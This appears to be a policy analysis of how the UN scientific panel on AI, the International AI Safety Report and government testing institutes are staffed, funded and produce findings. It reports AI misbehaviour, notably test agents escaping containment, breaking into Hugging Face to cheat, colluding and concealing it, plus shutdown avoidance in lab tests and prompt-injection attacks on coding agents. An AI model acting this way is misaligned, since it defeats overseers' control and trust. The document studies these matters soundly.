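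I know of no worldwide arrangement on frontier AI in which a finding automatically triggers action. The nearest case is again European. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to. In New York, states removed much weaker links between study and action, such as the promise of a non-binding resolution.

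A body that depends on the General Assembly's votes also has to give each bloc a place in it. The UN Panel does this through paired co-chairs, geographical balance and a limit of two members per nationality. The G77 also wanted capacity-building, which it called its first priority. Smaller groups of states have gone ahead without these provisions or a vote by other states. Britain invited 30 nations to Bletchley, and the United States and China announced a dialogue between themselves in September 2026. But most of the world has no reason to feel bound by what such groups find. The UN Panel won 117 votes, though not that of the United States, whose developers produce the most notable AI models.

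## How experts are chosen and kept independent

In February 2026, the General Assembly voted on a single list of 40 candidates for the UN Panel's 40 seats. The candidates had been chosen inside the UN system over the previous three months. Outsiders know the selection rules fairly well but very little about why these candidates were chosen over others.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The UN accepted applications to the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025, according to its *FAQ* on the panel. Anyone except employees of the UN system could apply. Under the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants for the unpaid post submitted a form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. The UN was looking for specialists in AI, in its applications (such as health, climate and transport) and in related subjects such as ethics, international law and public policy.

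Even people nominated by governments had to submit the application form by the deadline for the UN to consider them.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. ITU, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, Guterres called this review independent. The review may well have been independent of governments, but all three bodies also supply staff to the panel's secretariat, so they were assessing people their own staff would soon work for.

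Guterres then chose 40 candidates. The Assembly had told him to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, region, gender and states' nominations, within the cap of two people per nationality or affiliation. The UN's account of the process does not include a shortlist, scores or reasons for choosing one candidate over another. The American complaint about a "nontransparent" selection therefore has some basis, though it may also have had other motives.

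CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Guterres presented the list on 4 February and said all members would serve independently of any government, company or institution. Eight days later the Assembly voted on all the names together, which was awkward for a state such as Ukraine that objected to only one of them.

### Who the 40 are

The table groups the members by their short biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*. Türkiye belongs to two regional groups and counts here as Western, as in UN elections.

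| UN regional group | Members | Main employer | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US and Canada) | 15 | University | 26 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | Large US technology company | 4 |
| Africa | 8 | Other company | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Public research body | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Charity or news organisation | 2 |
| | | Not stated | 2 |

The Western group holds 15 of the panel's 40 seats with fewer than 30 of the UN's 193 member states, while Africa holds eight seats with 54 states. The panel is also less geographically spread than its members' nationalities suggest, because many work abroad. Four of the eight Africans are professors in Europe or North America. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches at Washington University in St. Louis. At least eight members hold posts at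 American universities, although the UN lists only two as Americans. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most that the cap on affiliation permits.

AI researchers tend to move to where the computers and salaries are, so a panel without emigrants would know less. But a developing country probably gains less expertise at home from a member who lives abroad.

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Judging by their biographies, about 32 of the 40 work mainly in computer science or AI. The other eight are a journalist, a philosopher, a scholar of children's rights, a specialist in AI governance, two physicists, a physician and an economist. Only the biography of Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, mentions frontier AI. Each biography is a few sentences long, so this is weak evidence of what the other 39 know (Bengio's doesn't mention AI safety, which has been his main subject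 for years). The best argument for having company employees on the panel is that knowledge of frontier models is scarce outside the companies that build them.

### How the Safety Report and the IPCC choose

The International AI Safety Report has a selection process with fewer steps. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and Bengio, whom Britain chose as chair, assembles the writers. States don't vote on the writers, and there is no limit on how many can come from one country or university. Advisers nominated by governments can comment on drafts but can't choose the writers or delete passages. The first edition stated that its independent experts had full discretion over the content.

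This arrangement limits most governments' influence, but it relies heavily on one government and on Bengio. Other states had no vote on his appointment and would have none on his successor's. He also co-chairs the UN Panel, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988, gives governments a role at nearly every stage. Governments and some observer organisations nominate authors. Governments also elect the bureau, the group of scientists that leads each assessment and picks the authors from the nominees. Oweke notes that a plenary of all member states decides the policies on conflicts of interest and on what experts may do. At the end, government delegates approve the summary line by line.

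A government can't easily dismiss a report as the work of outsiders when its own nominees helped write it. But when governments also elect the bureau that leads the panel, those elections can become political. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether it could replace the IPCC's chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson. The following year the United States backed another candidate, and Watson lost. Whether or not the memo affected the outcome, it shows how lobbyists can try to influence the choice of a panel's leaders through a government that votes on it. The UN Panel's members elect their own co-chairs, which makes this kind of lobbying much harder.

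### Distance from governments and from the UN

Members of the UN Panel serve in a personal capacity, meaning they speak for themselves and not for a state or an employer. They have the legal status of experts on mission, a category for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source.

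Under a 1946 convention, experts on mission also have immunity from legal proceedings for what they say and write in the course of their work. In 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that the convention covered Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whose government had kept him from travelling to present a UN report on human rights. This protection has some value for a member from a country where it is risky to criticise the government's AI programme.

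The promise covers only instructions, though, and governments can usually influence members without giving any. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, chairs his country's national AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Both presumably know which conclusions their governments would prefer. The UN openly lists government among the members' backgrounds, so it did not try to exclude people with such ties. Excluding them would have ruled out some well-informed experts.

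States also wanted to keep the panel independent of the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that some give governments self-serving advice on procedure. States therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the resolution refers instead to capacities across the UN, including an inter-agency working group.

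The office ended up running the secretariat anyway, with its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, as coordinator. The panel's July report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine of them, including Gill, come from his office, and these nine handle all the coordination, fundraising and communications. The office therefore helped to review the candidates and now also raises the money for their work.

The panel is partly separated from its secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University help edit and draft the panel's text and answer to the panel on its substance, but they must share what they produce within the secretariat. The UN states in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, want a clearer separation because the secretariat's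 office has its own policy mandate.

### Four employees of technology companies

Oweke writes that states agreed much more readily on keeping the panel independent of large technology companies, but he notes that four of the 40 members hold their main posts at such companies in the United States. The UN's list includes four such members: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads research at Google DeepMind; Nickel, who works at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce. Nobody on the list is from OpenAI or Anthropic. The cap on affiliation could not prevent the four appointments because it limits each company to two seats but doesn't limit the industry's total, so in principle 20 companies could have filled the panel.

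Guterres's assurance that members are independent of any company can only mean that they don't take orders from one. Members are unpaid, so these four presumably live on their employers' salaries while they assess their employers' industry. The work is also substantial, with more than 60 online meetings and a three-day plenary in the three months after the panel's first meeting.

The main safeguard is disclosure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after their appointment. But the resolution does not require these declarations to be published, assign anyone to review them, or specify what happens when a conflict is found. In the same text, states required donations to be made public, so the lack of a similar rule for declarations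 is probably not an oversight.

The duty also became somewhat less precise when it became compulsory. Rev2 of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) referred to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, but the final text says "all conflicts of interest". A member could argue that this no longer covers merely perceived conflicts, which most of the public criticism is about.

The EU is stricter with the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. The European Commission asked for experts who would "remain independent of any AI provider", a condition that all four company employees on the UN Panel would probably fail. Each of the 60 EU experts also files a public declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The EU has less need for insiders because the Commission can demand documents from developers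 and the UN Panel can't. The UN Panel's company members give it some understanding of how the laboratories work, though their duty of confidentiality presumably stops them from sharing the most useful facts.

There is little evidence on whether these jobs have affected what the panel writes. In September 2026 a reporter asked Barral, a Google executive, about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone. She answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her job may not explain that view, since Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for technology companies, also argued against loud or apocalyptic talk at the same event.

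Critics have since accused the panel of being too lenient with companies. Its first thematic brief covered a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated this mainly as misalignment, meaning that a model pursued aims its makers had not intended. They see it as a failure of security and oversight at OpenAI that ordinary corporate liability would be enough to address. However, the passages they quote show that the panel traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" and also discussed civil liability.

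The brief's focus on loss of control also fits Bengio's research at least as well as it fits any company's interests. In July, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues had already complained that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some of its most prominent members, though they did not doubt those members' integrity. They propose that the panel explain how it picks and ranks its topics. Stricter disclosure would not address their concern, because Bengio's research focus is already well known.

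### The dispute over funders

Ahmed (2026) investigated the panel's funding ties for the British news outlet Byline Times. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published on 25 September 2026, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which the panel assesses.

In its July report, the panel acknowledges that it could not have done its work without four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. None is an AI developer, although the resolution would have allowed developers to donate. But the Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet, while criticising the newspaper's links to Omidyar. The disclosure did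 not give the size of the investment, and the network and the fund may be separate legal entities. Even so, the same philanthropy has funded the panel and invested in a company whose work the panel cites as evidence.

The donor list does not establish a similar tie to OpenAI, but one panel member's job does, in a sense, because they work for Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Another member works for Google, a large investor in Anthropic. The UN publishes both employers on its website.

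According to Ahmed's headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This may be a smaller concession than it sounds, because the resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts but does not bar those who have them. The UN can therefore admit conflicts and still maintain that the panel is impartial. In its FAQ, written before the July report, the UN had similarly argued that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel's advice impartial.

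Outsiders have no good way to check that claim. Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues found no declarations by individual members, and no information on how much each donor gave, in what form or on what conditions. They added that this was not evidence of capture. It is also hard to tell what an investor in Anthropic would want from the panel. A report that stressed the dangers of frontier AI might lead to costly regulation, or it might help a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals.

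The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The July critics want the UN Panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money goes to a particular piece of work. A pool would do little to address concerns about Omidyar's shares, since the donors' identities would still matter.

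The critics also have ties. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both critiques, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Two short notes at the end of the July article disclose these ties. The UN could publish similar notes about each of the panel's 40 members without amending the resolution.

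## How a report is written, reviewed and approved

Once a panel has its members, somebody has to decide what the report will cover, whose comments the writers must answer and who has the final say on each sentence. Governments have the final say on the IPCC's summary, Bengio and his writers on the International AI Safety Report, and the 40 members on the UN Panel's report. Who has the final say affects how soon a report can appear and how easily a government can disown it afterwards.

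### Governments and the IPCC's summaries

An IPCC report begins with an outline, which experts draft at a meeting and member governments then amend and approve. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review and a second for both experts and governments. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. Its August 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew about 78,000 comments. Governments had approved the outline in September 2017, so this report, one of several in a cycle, took almost four years.

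Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, in a meeting that lasts a week or more. The chair moves on to the next sentence only when nobody objects, so any determined government can in effect block a sentence. The authors also attend and can refuse changes that the underlying chapters don't support. A delegation can therefore often weaken or delete a true statement, but it would struggle to insert a false one. The chapters run to thousands of pages, and governments accept them as a whole without going through the wording.

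If delegates cannot agree, the IPCC's rules allow a government to have its differing view recorded. But delegates usually find wording that everyone can tolerate, so readers of the finished summary see little of what governments disagreed about.

Scientific doubt is easier to see because authors use a fixed vocabulary for it. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "likely" means at least 66%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Negotiators can compare "medium confidence" in one chapter with the same phrase in another.

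### The chair's last word in the Safety Report

Bengio's writers also send out drafts for comment. The reviewers include the advisers governments nominated, civil society groups, and companies whose models the report discusses, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of these reviewers can block a sentence. A company has an interest in how the writers describe its products, but it may also be the only reviewer able to spot a technical mistake.

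The writers record disagreement by describing the range of expert opinion. In the first edition they wrote that views on whether humans could lose control of AI vary "greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe, according to e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, a repost of a press summary. This is more honest than an average would be, but a minister can't tell whether "some" means one expert in twenty or half the field, and the writers have no fixed scale like the IPCC's.

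In the second edition, Bengio's group found that general-purpose AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and work without supervision. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The group also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release might miss a dangerous ability.

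The UN Panel relies on this edition for some of its most important statements, citing it for the evidence dilemma, for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the judgement that existing ways of governing AI are insufficient. Governments that find these claims in both reports are therefore not seeing two fully independent findings.

### Four months to the UN Panel's first report

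The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Oweke explains that its bureau of two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to develop the panel's procedures while the work was under way.

The members met online more than 60 times but had little time to write the report. Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half, with figures that ran through May, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the briefing. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and the editors from the United Nations University helped. The panel describes no review by outside experts before publication. It calls the report a foundation for wider consultation, which suggests that most of the consultation was still to come.

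No government could block a sentence of the text, but it is less clear whether a single panel member could, and the panel gives no voting rule. In the disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. It also calls its members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Ressa described the text as "the minimum we all agree on". These descriptions don't quite match, since a text that all 40 members accepted in full would hardly need the disclaimer.

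The panel's stated task includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus. It mostly does this by setting conflicting studies side by side. On jobs, for instance, it cites American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish data in which AI had almost no effect. It names no dissenting members. It describes no split over loss of control, although Bengio's first Safety Report had found one only 18 months earlier. Readers can't tell from the panel's report whether expert opinion shifted in the meantime.

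| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel's first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the outline | Governments | Chair and writers, with advice from governments' nominees | The members |
| Who comments on drafts | Experts, then experts and governments | Governments' nominees, companies and civil society groups | No outside review described |
| Who can block a sentence | Any government, in the summary | Chair and writers | The members, under no stated voting rule |
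| How disagreement appears | Governments can have differing views recorded | Range of expert opinion in words | Conflicting studies, no named dissenters |
| How writers express confidence | Fixed scales | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | Six to seven years for a cycle | About a year between editions | Four months |

### What the panel found about frontier AI

The panel's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Much of its concern is about agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. It found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Experimenters often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but are weak evidence of how often it would happen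 in ordinary use.

The panel found that testing agents one at a time cannot show what happens when many interact, for example if they collude. This is separate from the problem of models that hide their abilities in tests.

The main evidence on AI that helps to build AI comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on tasks of eight hours. These results date from 2024, and the panel warned that they are a lower bound because models have improved since. It also cited a report that developers now use AI to generate 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make control harder. But the share of code is a rough guide to any speed-up, because research involves more than writing code and much of that code is routine.

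The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and more striking. CyberGym tests whether an agent can reproduce known weaknesses in real software, across 1,507 tasks. The best models of 2026 succeeded on 83.1% of them, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier. The panel also described how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Agents are also easy targets. By hiding instructions in documents or code that the agents read, attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

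Much of the case study on Mythos relies on what Anthropic published about its own model, with further evidence from Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. The panel acknowledges the general problem of relying on developers' own accounts, writing that developers have begun to withhold models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they define those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them.

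### Gaps and slips

The panel listed several subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions, including the use of AI by terrorists or other non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make these weapons, but the panel considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. It did not cover military aspects of the subject because of its mandate.

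The panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to companies' voluntary commitments, and found little evidence on how well any of them work. This gap probably matters more than the previous one to anyone who wants to negotiate limits, because a government could accept everything the panel wrote about the dangers and still not know which measures would reduce them.

The report also has some small errors that suggest haste. In the summary, the panel wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the economics chapter gives roughly 60%, starts from 1940, and covers only the United States. The panel reported a "1,000% surge" in the number of security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox each month, but the figures it gives, from 20 or 30 to 423, are a rise of at least 1,300%. It also listed the second International AI Safety Report as two separate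 sources in the references. None of these errors changes a conclusion, but outside review would very likely have caught them.

Outside reviewers might also have queried some of the examples. In a passage on open models, the panel names GigaChat, a product of Sberbank, which employs the panel's Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. It also lists Sberbank's AI Journey conference among the venues where developers, states and scientists already talk. The panel praises Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes that another member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba's cloud business. Any survey of open models would mention Qwen, and there are good reasons to include a Russian example, but the IPCC's authors would have had to answer questions about such choices in writing.

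In an IPCC plenary, some delegation would surely also have tried to remove the sentences that come close to recommending policies. The panel is not allowed to make such recommendations, and both co-chairs refused several times to do so at the launch. Yet the panel wrote in its report that agentic AI "demands action" and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the design of systems that spread persuasive content, whereas regulators have so far concentrated on the content itself. It also called a permanent UN platform for talks between states and developers "one promising option".

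The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has promised its first comprehensive report for 2027, in time for the second UN Dialogue, in New York that May. That gives the members about ten months, more than twice as long as they had for the first report.

### Updates between reports

Even a yearly report is slow for this subject, so Bengio's group published two short updates between its first and second editions, in October and November 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk. The chair and writers kept control of the text, as they do for the full report.

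Thematic briefs from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, as Oweke notes. The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September 2026, about two months after the event it examines.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing for cyberattack skills had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the agents did so to cheat on the test and that no customer data was stolen. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-written.

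The brief describes how the agents behaved as a group. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They coordinated through an internal software tool that was not designed for communication between agents, and they concealed their attempts to cheat. OpenAI's defences failed in several places at once, which the panel listed as network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

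The panel distinguishes two ways an AI system can go wrong. A system may make a mistake because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and a more competent system will make fewer such mistakes. A capable system may also work consistently towards a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, which the panel calls misalignment. Greater competence can make misalignment worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The panel classified the Hugging Face incident as misalignment.

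Its main finding is that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably control agents, particularly as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. Bengio argued that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since one company's failure could spread across borders.

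*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an autonomous system. People did stop the system in this incident, and the panel wrote only that the main risk factors had come together. It separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

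The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version". As with its July report, the panel had to rely on what OpenAI and others had made available.

Tucker and colleagues object to the choice of case, its framing and the proposed solution. They fear a dangerous precedent in which scientists advising governments treat corporate misbehaviour as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". This criticism is somewhat unfair, because the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But the panel then called the way agents are trained "the more insidious and grave concern", and the critics dispute that ranking.

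The ranking has practical consequences. If OpenAI was simply careless, liability law and ordinary security rules should prevent most repeats, but if current training methods give agents goals of their own, the same thing could happen to a careful company. One incident can't settle which explanation is right, because poor security and misaligned agents were both present. Bengio replies that researchers have seen misaligned goals elsewhere too. They have, but the case then depends on that wider research as much as on the Hugging Face incident.

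Guterres supported the brief on the day it came out and encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX. Outsiders were thus invited to comment after publication, whereas the IPCC collects their comments before it publishes. This may be the only workable order for a brief about a recent event, but journalists and ministers are most likely to read the first version, which has had the least review.

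### What government approval buys, and what it costs

The best-known complaint about line-by-line approval comes from Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the IPCC's chapter on international climate cooperation. He wrote that delegates in Berlin in 2014 removed almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject because every controversial passage made some government uncomfortable. The full chapter kept the material, but far fewer officials read the chapters. The subject probably made the cuts worse, since the delegates were editing an assessment of agreements their own governments were negotiating. An approved summary on limits for frontier AI would have the same problem, with the United States and China both taking part in the approval.

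Government approval can produce strong text. In 2021, the IPCC's member governments, including large oil exporters, agreed to the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet. Their agreement showed negotiators what those governments were prepared to accept, which negotiators could not have learned from the same statement by scientists alone.

Even so, a government can approve a text and later decline to endorse it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the report. Approval binds governments only in a weak, political sense. After approving a summary, they cannot easily dismiss the science as somebody else's opinion, but they can still refuse to act on it.

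Bengio defended the UN Panel's approach at the launch. He argued that preferences distort the truth when the two are mixed, and cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He said people who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep the science separate from the policy. Ressa added that this separation was why the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

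There is little evidence for her claim so far. Fudan University, in Shanghai, praised the report for the high degree of consensus its authors had reached in a short time. But a university's praise doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, and the United States had voted against the panel's appointment. No government has had to say which of the panel's findings it accepts. The panel's disclaimer states that the report represents no government's views, so any government can ignore it with little consequence.

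Expert control does not remove the pressure to soften findings either. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the floor of the panel's concern. An IPCC plenary works in much the same way, except that its delegates arrive with instructions and with industries to protect, while members of the UN Panel argue as individuals. The UN Panel's text was probably softened less for that reason, though nobody outside the panel has seen the earlier drafts.

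The strongest argument for expert control of reports on frontier AI is speed. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling at least every seven months, as in the study the panel cites, it would double ten times during a six-year IPCC cycle, a thousandfold increase, and five times in the three years that the UN's biodiversity body takes. Governments would be approving sentences about systems that were long out of use.

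Governments could still approve a one-page summary of the panel's main findings. At each UN Dialogue, after the experts had published the full report, governments could record which of these findings they accept. The experts would keep control of their text, and any refusal to accept a finding would at least be public. But the states that negotiated the UN Dialogue settled for consultations on "common understandings", and a government that objected to the panel's existence would have little reason to review its findings line by line.

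## How government institutes test models together

The UN Panel and Bengio's group assess other people's published research, and there may be hardly any on the newest models. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only approved partners could use it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, so most academics could not run their own tests.

Independent evidence about a model tends to come late, even when the model is publicly available. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. None documented access to a model before release, so their findings arrived after the developers had decided to release the models. To get evidence earlier, a government needs staff who can test a model and a developer willing to share it before release. AI institutes provide the staff.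 They have worked together on a common testing method, but each has to arrange its own access to unreleased models.

### A network of ten members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same members in July.

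China is not a member of the network, and no Chinese institute is listed as a participant in any of its three published exercises. The network has still tested models in Chinese, with Singapore and Australia running tests in Mandarin and Canada preparing those in Cantonese. If Chinese and American officials compare testing practices, they will do so in their own bilateral dialogue.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name earlier in 2025, renaming it the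 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). The network's focus on measurement probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in.

The network's work changed less than its new name suggests, because the joint exercises had been about testing methods from the start. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which covers how to choose tests, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. It is non-binding advice for outside evaluators. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025, so for more than a year the network has published writing about tests but no new joint tests.

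### One model, three scores

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two agents for fraud and data leaks, two open models for hacking, all unnamed |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Five kinds of harmful request in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking puzzles |
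| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore in every language, Japan and Australia in one each | Singapore, France and South Korea for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Main figures | Scores for the same model up to 9.4 points apart | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable on average | About 46% and 23% of tasks passed on average |

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They knew two of their three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) were probably too easy for it, but used them anyway because they wanted to find out whether three institutes testing the same model would get the same result.

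When three government institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Their methods looked nearly identical. All three showed the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step before answering, and Singapore and the United States used the same eight problems.

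The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the program that extracts the final number from the model's text. A model that reaches the limit mid-reasoning never gets to the solution, and the test counts this as a mistake. The program can miss a correct number if it expects a different format. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. On these figures, about three-fifths of the errors Singapore had first counted against the model came from the test.

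The British score stayed at 94.8%, and the published margins of error for the British and American scores do not overlap. Britain apparently used different solved problems, which may explain the rest of the gap. The institutes found the faults because their scores differed, which prompted them to look. If all three had used the same faulty program, they would have agreed on a wrong score. The institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests, which would at least stop anyone from adjusting a method after seeing the result.

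On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the institutes deliberately used different testing methods. Singapore and Britain gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 and 73.3 out of 100, respectively. The American team wrote more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. None of these scores is wrong, but the model would have exceeded a treaty limit of 80 only in the American test.

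There is a good case for using the American approach to test dangerous abilities, since a determined criminal would also put effort into the instructions. But the score then partly measures the testers' skill. A shared method would therefore have to fix how much effort testers put into improving the model's performance, as well as the model version, questions, instructions, length limit and scoring program.

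### The same question in ten languages

The February 2025 exercise had a cybersecurity part and a larger part on languages, which *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The institutes wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, along with attempts at jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.

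Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, with rates of acceptable answers within about 10 to 15% of the English level. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, English answers were about 8 points worse than those in the best other language for one model and 14 points worse for the other. Because these results come from single runs on two models, they are better evidence that language affects safeguards than of the size of the effect.

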